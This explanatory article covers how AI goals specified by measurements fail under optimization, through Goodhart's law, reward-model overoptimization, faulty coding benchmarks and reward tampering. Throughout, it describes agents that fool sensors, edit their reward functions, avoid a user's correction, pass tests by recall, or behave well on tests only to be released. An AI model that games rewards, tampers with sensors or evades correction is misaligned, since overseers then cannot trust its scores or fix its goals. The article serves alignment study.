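# Specifying AI goals by outcomes or by indicators, and how each fails under optimization

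## Goals about the world and goals about readings of it

The designers of an AI system have to define success in a form that a machine can use. They can define it as a state of the world, such as an apricot being on the plate, or as a reading meant to track the world, such as a camera showing an apricot on the plate. In ordinary conditions both definitions cover the same situations, so a designer can switch from one to the other without noticing. They cover different situations when a system gets good at satisfying whichever definition its designers chose. The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. It has an older history in economics and public administration, where governments use statistics to guide policy.

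*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes a machine that is meant to put one apricot on a plate. A camera sends the machine video of the room. A human observer also watches, and each time she sees an apricot on the plate, she presses a button that sends the machine a reward. As long as the button presses coincide with real apricots, learning to produce the reward signal is the same as learning to put apricots on plates.

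Arbital lists four ways the reward signal can arrive without a real apricot on the plate. The machine might fool the observer with easily made fake apricots, gain control of the button, change the relation between the button and the signal, or take over the incoming channel. Fooling the observer is *reward gaming*, because the machine exploits a flaw in the measure but leaves the measuring process intact. Seizing the button or the channel is *sensor tampering*, because it changes what the measuring process reports without bringing about the result. The designers had assumed that the only effective way to get the reward was to put a real apricot on the plate, but a more capable machine can get it in other ways.

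### State, observation and reward

A little notation makes the difference exact.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the apricot example |
|---|---|---|
| s | State: the full condition of the world, whether or not anyone sees it | Where the apricot, plate, camera, button and observer are, and what condition they are in |
| o | Observation: what reaches the system from the world | The camera image and the button signal |
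| a | Action: what the system does | A movement of a robot arm |
| r | Reward: a number the system receives after acting | 1 when the button signal arrives, otherwise 0 |
| G(s) | Outcome: the state of the world that the designer wants, as a function of the true state | 1 if a real apricot is on the plate, otherwise 0 |
| M(o) | Indicator: a reading meant to track the outcome | 1 if the button signal arrives, otherwise 0 |

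An *outcome-based specification* is a goal over G(s), and an *indicator-based specification* is a goal over M(o). The state s includes the camera and the button, so an action that changes the world can also change how the readings depend on it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The system learns from the reward, so nobody has to show it a correct action. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on past observations. Some systems also learn a *world model*, an internal representation of how the world works, and use it to predict the results of their actions. The presence of an apricot would be a *latent variable* in such a model, a quantity that the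 system infers from its observations but never observes directly.

In a computer game, a programmer can often compute the reward from the true state, because the program holds that state in memory. A robot in a kitchen has no such access, so its reward must come from an instrument or a person. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same contrast through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, seeing it only through the screen and acting on it only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is made of the same sort of parts. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded", and they say one mark of an embedded agent is that it lacks well-defined input and output channels. The apricot machine is in Emmy's position, because its camera and button are objects in the room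 that it can reach.

### The objective of a planner and the signal in training

Arbital describes the apricot machine as "defined or trained to want" a certain percept. Defining a machine to want something and training it to want something are different uses of a specification and need separate treatment.

Either kind of goal can serve as the objective of a planner, a program that compares possible actions by their predicted results. With an outcome-based objective, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of Σ P(s | a) G(s), the sum over possible resulting states of each state's probability times its worth. With an indicator-based objective, it maximizes Σ P(o | a) M(o), the same sum taken over possible readings. Suppose, for illustration, that fetching a real apricot succeeds nine times in ten, that the button signal follows whenever it succeeds, and that wiring the button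 shut produces the signal 99 times in a hundred. Fetching the apricot scores 0.90 under either objective, but wiring the button scores 0.99 under the indicator-based objective and 0 under the outcome-based one, so only the outcome-based planner fetches the apricot.

A goal over states of the world differs from a goal over readings, even though every system learns about the world through its observations. The two planners have the same camera, button and beliefs, but they treat the button's signal differently. The outcome planner uses the signal as evidence about the plate, so it discounts the signal once it knows that it has wired the button itself. The indicator planner is scored on getting the signal, regardless of what produced it. The outcome planner can still go wrong, because it needs a world model in which "a real apricot on the plate" has a definite and correct meaning, and such a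 model is hard to supply.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal planner, is indicator-based. Demski and Garrabrant use it as a foil. The agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones (a program of length ℓ gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ). It then chooses the action with the highest expected value of r_k + … + r_m, the sum of rewards from the present step k to the last step m. The environment appears in the formula only as a program that turns actions into observations and rewards, so no term stands for any feature of the world that the designer might care about.

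The other use of a specification is as a training signal. Engineers run the system, score what it does, and let the training algorithm adjust it towards higher scores, without writing an objective into it. This leaves open what the trained system will pursue, if anything. The two central problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) are whether a trained system will itself be an optimizer and, if so, what its objective will be and how to align it. The paper distinguishes the *base optimizer*, the training process, from a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself carries out optimization. It warns that safety properties of the base optimizer's objective may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. A system trained on M(o) could therefore come to pursue M(o), G(s), or something else that correlated with both during training.

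Arbital describes a toy problem in which the world consists of variables E₁ to Eₙ, and E₁ is the apricot on the plate. In the first phase, engineers restrict the system's actions so that only E₁ to Eₘ vary and the rest stay at zero, which makes the reward exactly equal to E₁. When the engineers lift the restriction, some settings of the remaining variables yield reward more easily, with no apricot on the plate. Arbital expects that a system built with standard methods would earn its reward through apricots in the first phase and through the easier route afterwards, but notes that nobody had tested the problem. The designers want the system to use its wider range of actions to get apricots more effectively. However, the first-phase data fit "pursue E₁" and "pursue the reward" equally well, so nothing in the data favors the goal the designers intended.

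### Terms in the literature

Writers on this subject use different terms for outcomes and indicators. Taylor et al. (2016) list "generalizable environmental goals" among eight research topics for aligning machine learning systems. The topic is how to build systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment instead of goals defined directly on their sensory data. An environmental goal is the same thing as an outcome-based specification. *Stable Pointers to Value II* adopts the term and connects it with *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of a narrow measurement channel instead of pursuing the goal that the channel was meant to measure. "Measurement" usually means an indicator, while "proxy" means any stand-in for the true objective. A thermometer reading and the description "the room is at 21 degrees" are both proxies for the comfort of a room, but only the reading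 is an indicator. The description concerns the world, but it is an incomplete statement of the outcome because it leaves out noise, damp and light, so it can fail even when every instrument works perfectly.

The most confusing term is "outcome reward", from the training of language models. A model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A program compares the answer with a stored key or runs the code against tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer or code passes. Practitioners call this an outcome reward because it depends on the final result, unlike *process supervision*, in which a person or another model scores each step of the reasoning.

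Both are indicators in the sense of the table above. The checker receives a string of text or a test report, and the reward is a function of what it receives. For an arithmetic problem with a correct key, the gap between M(o) and G(s) may be tiny. For software it can be wide, because the customer wants a program that works on every input it will meet, while the tests cover only a sample. A model with access to the test files may also be able to edit them. Scoring the steps narrows some gaps and opens others, because a judge who rates each step can also be mistaken or misled. Choosing to score the process or the result determines which part of the behavior to look at, but not whether the goal concerns the world or a reading.

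### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the general observation that good readings become unreliable under pressure, comes from British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank had him estimate the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable in the study, published in 1970. This gave officials an argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, because they could then steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone. They dropped the limits in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money, a measure that includes bank deposits paying interest, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied.

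Critics blamed the breakdown on lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of it to the change of regime, because banks that were free to compete offered much better interest on deposits, which changed the behavior his equation had summarized. He had also noticed that similar equations failed in most developed countries around the same time, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the local central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference.

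*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the standard wording of Goodhart's law, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular wording came later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in an article on audit in British universities, gave the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research terms, she was writing there about examination performance.

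The older wording is more careful because it describes a tendency in a relationship between quantities. The popular version leaves out the relationship and presents the tendency as a certainty, which can lead readers to conclude that no target can ever work. Applied to AI, the regularity is the correlation between M(o) and G(s) in the conditions where the designers checked it, and the pressure is *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly the chosen action or policy has been selected for a high score. Neither wording explains how the correlation fails, and later writers have distinguished several mechanisms.

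Hennessy and Goodhart calculate the failure exactly in one case. A statistician fits a linear prediction model to honest data and publishes the model. The people it will score can then inflate their recorded characteristics at a cost. If the model gives a characteristic the weight β, and inflating it by an amount a costs (c/2)a², each person gains most by choosing a = β/c. Every prediction is then too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, people inflate the characteristic by half a unit and the prediction rises by a full unit. People inflate a characteristic more when the model gives it more weight, so the bias grows with the square of the weight.

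In the same model, a statistician who knows how hard the figures are to manipulate can correct for manipulation by lowering the equation's intercept by one unit, which makes the predictions as good as they were on honest data. People still inflate their figures, because anyone who stopped would score below the rest, and in the example each of them loses half a unit to effort that changes nothing. An indicator can therefore remain useful under heavy gaming if its user can predict how people will respond. This is a demanding condition, because the statistician has to know how hard manipulation is and which forms it can take. The designers of the apricot machine lacked this knowledge when they overlooked the fake apricots.

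### Why designers use indicators anyway

G(s) usually cannot be observed directly. Nobody can see, for example, whether a program is free of security flaws, or whether a chatbot's advice left its users better off a year later. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, often for a very large number of them, and a test suite or a rating model can supply each score within seconds. Two engineers who run the same tests on the same code will normally get the same number, which lets them compare systems and settle disputes.

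People who design metrics for human institutions have similar reasons. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says a metric should be immediate, simple, transparent, fair and resistant to corruption. Quick feedback lets participants learn what is expected of them, while transparency supports trust and is sometimes required by law. Designers have to trade these properties off against accuracy, and Manheim finds that they too often choose convenience. For example, counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs. He wants designers to make the trade-off deliberately and to imagine beforehand how people might game a proposed metric.

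Manheim also raises a problem for specifying goals by outcomes. Writing the goal as G(s) presupposes that the designer has a definite goal, and sometimes there is none. A committee whose members hold incompatible aims may have no coherent way to rank outcomes. Schools are supposed to prepare students for the job market, foster their curiosity, make them informed citizens and help them towards satisfying lives. Results on these aims are slow to appear, and the aims often conflict, so schools use grade averages, which are already available and easy for everyone to understand. For such cases he recommends structured discussion and a compromise that all sides can accept as good enough, and he adds that using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing.

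## Why selecting for a high reading selects for error

An indicator can differ from the outcome even when nobody tampers with it or tries to game it, because every reading contains some error. The option with the highest reading is usually a good one, but its reading is usually also too high, so the outcome tends to be worse than the reading indicates. How much worse depends on how often large errors occur and whether they affect good options or bad ones.

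### The best of a thousand options

Let V be the true value of an option, E the error in measuring it, and U = V + E the reading. V corresponds to G(s) in the earlier notation, and U to M(o). Suppose V and E are independent and each normally distributed with mean zero. We want to find E[V | U = u], the expected true value of an option whose reading is u.

To find it, write V = bU + W, a multiple of the reading plus a remainder, and choose b so that W and U have no correlation. This requires b = cov(V, U) / var(U). Because V and E are independent, cov(V, U) equals var(V), and var(U) equals var(V) + var(E). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the reading carries no information about W, which has mean zero. That leaves

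E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

With both variances equal to 1, a high reading is on average half true value and half error. The reading has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 options has an expected reading of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. Someone who could see V directly would get 3.2 on average. Searching a million options raises the expected reading to 6.9 and the expected true value to 3.4, so a larger search increases both the error and the true value.

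In this model, picking the highest reading is still the best strategy, a point Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits to Scott Garrabrant. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the forecast by halving it.

In an auction where every bidder makes an unbiased estimate of an item's value, the winner is probably someone who overestimated it. The *optimizer's curse* extends this to anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate. Choosing this way also favors the options that are hardest to estimate. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Although every estimate is unbiased, one of the losing actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

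Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful system that maximizes a proxy U for human values V will tend to find options where U is higher than V, because unusually high scores are most likely to occur there. The system doesn't have to be hostile to its designers for this to happen. A stronger system searches more options, so it can find smaller flaws in the proxy.

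The usual remedy is to discount high estimates from noisy sources, as the formula above does. This would solve the ten-action example if the decision-maker knew how noisy each estimate was. Arbital objects that estimates of noise also contain errors, and a wide enough search will find actions for which the discount is too small. The article adds that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

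### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the relationship between a measure and a goal. These often occur together but have different causes.

The worked example shows *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a measure also selects for the noise in it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. In AI, it happens when a developer generates 1,000 answers with a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score from a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. These predictions contain noise, so the chosen answer is on average worse than its score suggests.

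*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when options with extreme readings differ in kind from the ordinary ones on which designers checked the measure. A wind gauge may read correctly in a breeze but too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of the length of a language model's answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may favor length everywhere, even past the point where more words stop helping. In other experiments, they had seen language models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

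A strong correlation in ordinary conditions offers little protection against this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model can produce three answers, with quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the worst one 2 percent of the time. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and quality still have a correlation of 0.88 over the model's ordinary output, because the misjudged answer is so rare. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the highest score raises expected quality from 0.74 to 0.84. Drawing 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the worst answer is usually among them and has the highest score.

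*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but does not produce it. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a reward model may learn to use length to predict quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant also include a teacher who changes the grades, which is a case of sensor tampering.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals exploits someone else's reliance on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The AI counterpart would be a model that has the goal of being released, can identify the test its developers use, and behaves well on that test in order to be released. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiments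 too weak for such strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for models capable of them.

More precise measurement reduces regressional error. Reducing extremal error requires data from unusual cases, and reducing causal error requires experiments that change the measured feature directly. These remedies are less effective against an adversary, which can adapt to each improvement.

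### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns.

Suppose a designer keeps only the options whose reading exceeds a threshold t, and the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the remaining options falls back to the average for all options as t rises, because nearly all of them exceed the threshold only due to a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper bound, raising t increases the expected true value without limit.

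Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. The penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some policies then combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

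Such a policy can behave like the starting model almost all the time. Suppose that one in a thousand of its outputs has a reward of at least 10,000, which adds about 10 to its average reward. If the starting model exceeds a reward of x with probability 1/x³, it produces such an output once in a trillion attempts. Raising the frequency to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would add about 50,000 nats, and the penalty would prevent it.

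Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. The rewards for ordinary text looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of outputs would have increased the KL divergence from the base model by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so they may have missed heavy tails.

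Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that light-tailed, independent errors should not make true performance fall, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it falling. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the error depends on the true value. A variation on one of their examples shows how it could. Let V follow a standard normal distribution. Readings are exact when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range they carry normal error with variance 4. The error is unbiased at every value of V and has light tails. Even so, the expected true value of the selected options approaches 1 as the threshold rises, whereas with exact readings it would rise without limit. Very high readings come almost entirely from the mediocre options, because only those are measured with error.

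Other theoretical work also finds that the weight of the error's tail does not by itself determine how selection affects the outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and describes a case in which the outcome falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the expected outcome can fall without limit even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. A designer who has measured only the average size of the errors therefore cannot predict what strong selection will do to the outcome.

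### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Performance can also rise and then fall without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically for environments with a finite number of states and actions. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, the one in which total reward rises fastest. The environment allows only some combinations of frequencies, and these form a solid with flat faces.

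The same effect can occur in two dimensions, as with a walker in a walled field. Suppose the true reward is how far east the walker gets, and the proxy is progress in a direction 60 degrees north of east. At first, each meter walked in the proxy's direction takes the walker half a meter east. The walker then meets a straight wall that runs from south-east to north-west. The proxy can now rise only if the walker follows the wall north-west, where each meter adds about 0.26 to the proxy and subtracts about 0.71 from the true reward. If the proxy's direction were only 30 degrees north of east, the walker would turn south-east at the wall, and the true reward would keep rising.

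In a space with many dimensions, training runs into one face after another. Along each new segment of the path, the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward becomes more likely to fall. Declines are therefore more likely under stronger optimization and less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is using randomly drawn pairs of rewards in grid worlds, trees and random environments. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of their experiments. This shows that a decline is not inevitable, but the environments were small and artificial, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real training runs go wrong. An imperfect proxy can even be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which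 misstates the value of every option but still ranks them correctly.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows only that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the proxy has length 1, a path at an angle φ to it gains cos φ of proxy reward per unit of distance. Once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, at least one of the possible true rewards falls along that path. This is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, so training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is about 0.87. The proxy gains 1 per meter in the open field and 0.26 along the wall, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

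The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it also lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. The designer also needs a reliable value for the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the decline can in the worst case be as large as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgments of the true reward, and recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

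### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of this decline, using models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

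The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This formula peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

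Regressional error alone cannot produce this curve, because in the normal model the expected true value always rises with the reading. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Their formulas suggest that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimization would reduce the extremal error but leave the regressional error unchanged.

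The "true" reward in these experiments was itself the output of a model, so the results measure the gap between two indicators and omit the gap between the raters' labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of the work. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such ratings would have given the trick a high reward.

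Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far one can safely optimize against a proxy learned from a given amount of data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller allowance gives up possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41 percent.

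Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in that score. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They again used a model as the gold standard, this time one with 70 billion parameters. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

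*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal questions, compares a proxy reward with correct answers instead of with a gold model. The proxy reward rose during training while the model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 percent between two early checkpoints. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at that point, so a small divergence did not show that the proxy was still reliable in this case.

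### Test suites as faulty sensors

Software tests are indicators too. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks and found serious faults unrelated to gaming.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and had three experts review each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems.

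In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the solution and so rejected many correct ones. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name, even though that name isn't in the problem description. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one problem's tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in its description.

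About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are faulty. A flawless programmer without inside knowledge might therefore score no more than about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Near that limit, a model can score higher if it has learned what the tests require. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and found that each could reproduce original fixes or problem details from its training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Choosing the model with the highest score would then partly select for exposure to the answers. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in this conclusion, since contaminated benchmarks can make its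 rivals look better.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a human-supervised automated review flagged 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70 percent, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks.

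## Why an agent scored on readings gains by altering the sensor

A noisy reward model or a faulty test suite has flaws before anyone optimizes against it. An agent that acts in the same world as its sensors can also create new ones. If the agent plans to maximize the reading, M(o), changing what the sensor reports is another way to raise its score, and may be easier than doing the task.

### A choice between an apricot and a picture

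Suppose the apricot machine is a planner that gets 10 points whenever its camera shows an apricot on the plate. Fetching a real apricot loses it 3 points for time and energy and works 90 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Holding a picture of an apricot in front of the camera loses it 1 point and works 99 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, and the machine holds up the picture. If the 10 points depended on a real apricot being on the plate, the picture would score −1 and the machine would fetch the apricot.

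Making the machine better at fetching apricots would not change its choice, because even if it never dropped one, fetching would score only 7. The choice could change if an inspector caught 30 percent of the pictures and withheld the points. The picture's score would then fall to 5.9, just below the current score for fetching a real apricot.

Without the picture, fetching an apricot is the best action under both goals, so good early behavior is no evidence of which goal the machine has, as in Arbital's toy problem. An observer who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely should still think so after a thousand deliveries. The goals lead to different behavior only when the second action becomes available, perhaps because someone leaves a magazine in the room or the machine learns to plan further ahead.

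In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built a small maze in which an agent searches for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every observation arrives with a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead and at first explores normally. Once the sensor tile is within six steps, the agent stops looking for the dispenser and heads straight for the sensor tile. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful, because every action earns the maximum reward. Its goal and its way of planning stay the same throughout. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often such opportunities arise in practice.

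### Causal paths from action to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when tampering is an *instrumental goal*, meaning a way to get reward. The agent must be able to cause the tampering, and the tampering must raise the reward the agent observes. The paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which an arrow from one item (an action, a part of the environment or a reward) to another means that the first can affect the second. The agent can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward.

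The designers of the apricot machine intended its actions to change the plate, the plate to change the camera image, and the image to determine the reward. But the machine's actions can also affect the reward in ways that don't involve the plate.

| Kind of tampering | What the agent changes | Path to the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tampering | How the observation depends on the outcome | action → camera's view → image → reward | A self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived |
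| Reward-function tampering | The program that turns observations into rewards | action → scoring program → reward | An agent playing a video game exploits a bug to run its own code and raise its score |
| Feedback tampering | The information that people use to correct the scoring program | action → feedback → scoring program → reward | An agent replaces its manufacturer's update with one that always gives the maximum reward |

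Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, because it also changes the program that computes the reward. The car and the forged update are hypothetical, but the video-game bug exists in some versions of Super Mario, where a particular series of moves lets a player run arbitrary code. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it.

In one example of tampering with the reward function, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area on a small grid. One setting determines whether each diamond in the area adds or subtracts a point, and another does the same for rocks. The agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

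With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the agent can earn at most 1 point per step after the correction. It can earn 2 by avoiding the user and delivering only the rocks, or 3 by avoiding the user, flipping the diamond setting, and delivering everything. An agent that maximizes its observed reward therefore tampers with feedback by avoiding the correction, and also changes the reward function directly.

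Input tampering is harder to define. A camera still works normally when a picture is placed in front of it. Turning the camera also changes the image, but the designers may have intended the machine to look around. Everitt and colleagues therefore focus on how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task, such as whether a real apricot is on the plate. An agent tampers with its input if it changes this relationship beyond the range its designers intended. They describe the relationship, somewhat loosely, by how the observation would respond if someone changed the relevant feature. While the picture covers the lens, the image stays the same whether or not there is an apricot on the plate.

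An agent that steers by the same camera used to score it can't see what it is doing if it covers the lens. This loss partly offsets the gain from tampering. If the designers install a separate camera for scoring, the agent can cover that one and still see, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An arrow shows only that one thing may affect another. The effect may be too small to matter, or producing it may lose the agent too much reward. If using the picture lost the agent 5 points and worked half the time, the expected score would be 0, although the path from the picture to the reward would be the same. An agent that already receives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering. The analysis also assumes that the agent optimizes its reward, which a trained system may not do. Everitt and colleagues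 doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would stop increasingly capable agents indefinitely, and they also propose designs that remove the incentive.

The incentive also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a grid called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent is supposed to score with one block but can cover a camera and then score twice. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent counts future rewards, so the extra score later can make covering the camera worthwhile. Under MONA, the agent optimizes only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

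*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data the MONA researchers released, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. These figures confirm the published contrast but do not come from an independent training run. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, so an agent trained this way could still hold up the picture. It could also gain by misleading the overseer about an action's later usefulness.

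### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider an agent that can directly modify its inputs using an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, placed between it and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The program can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with any other.

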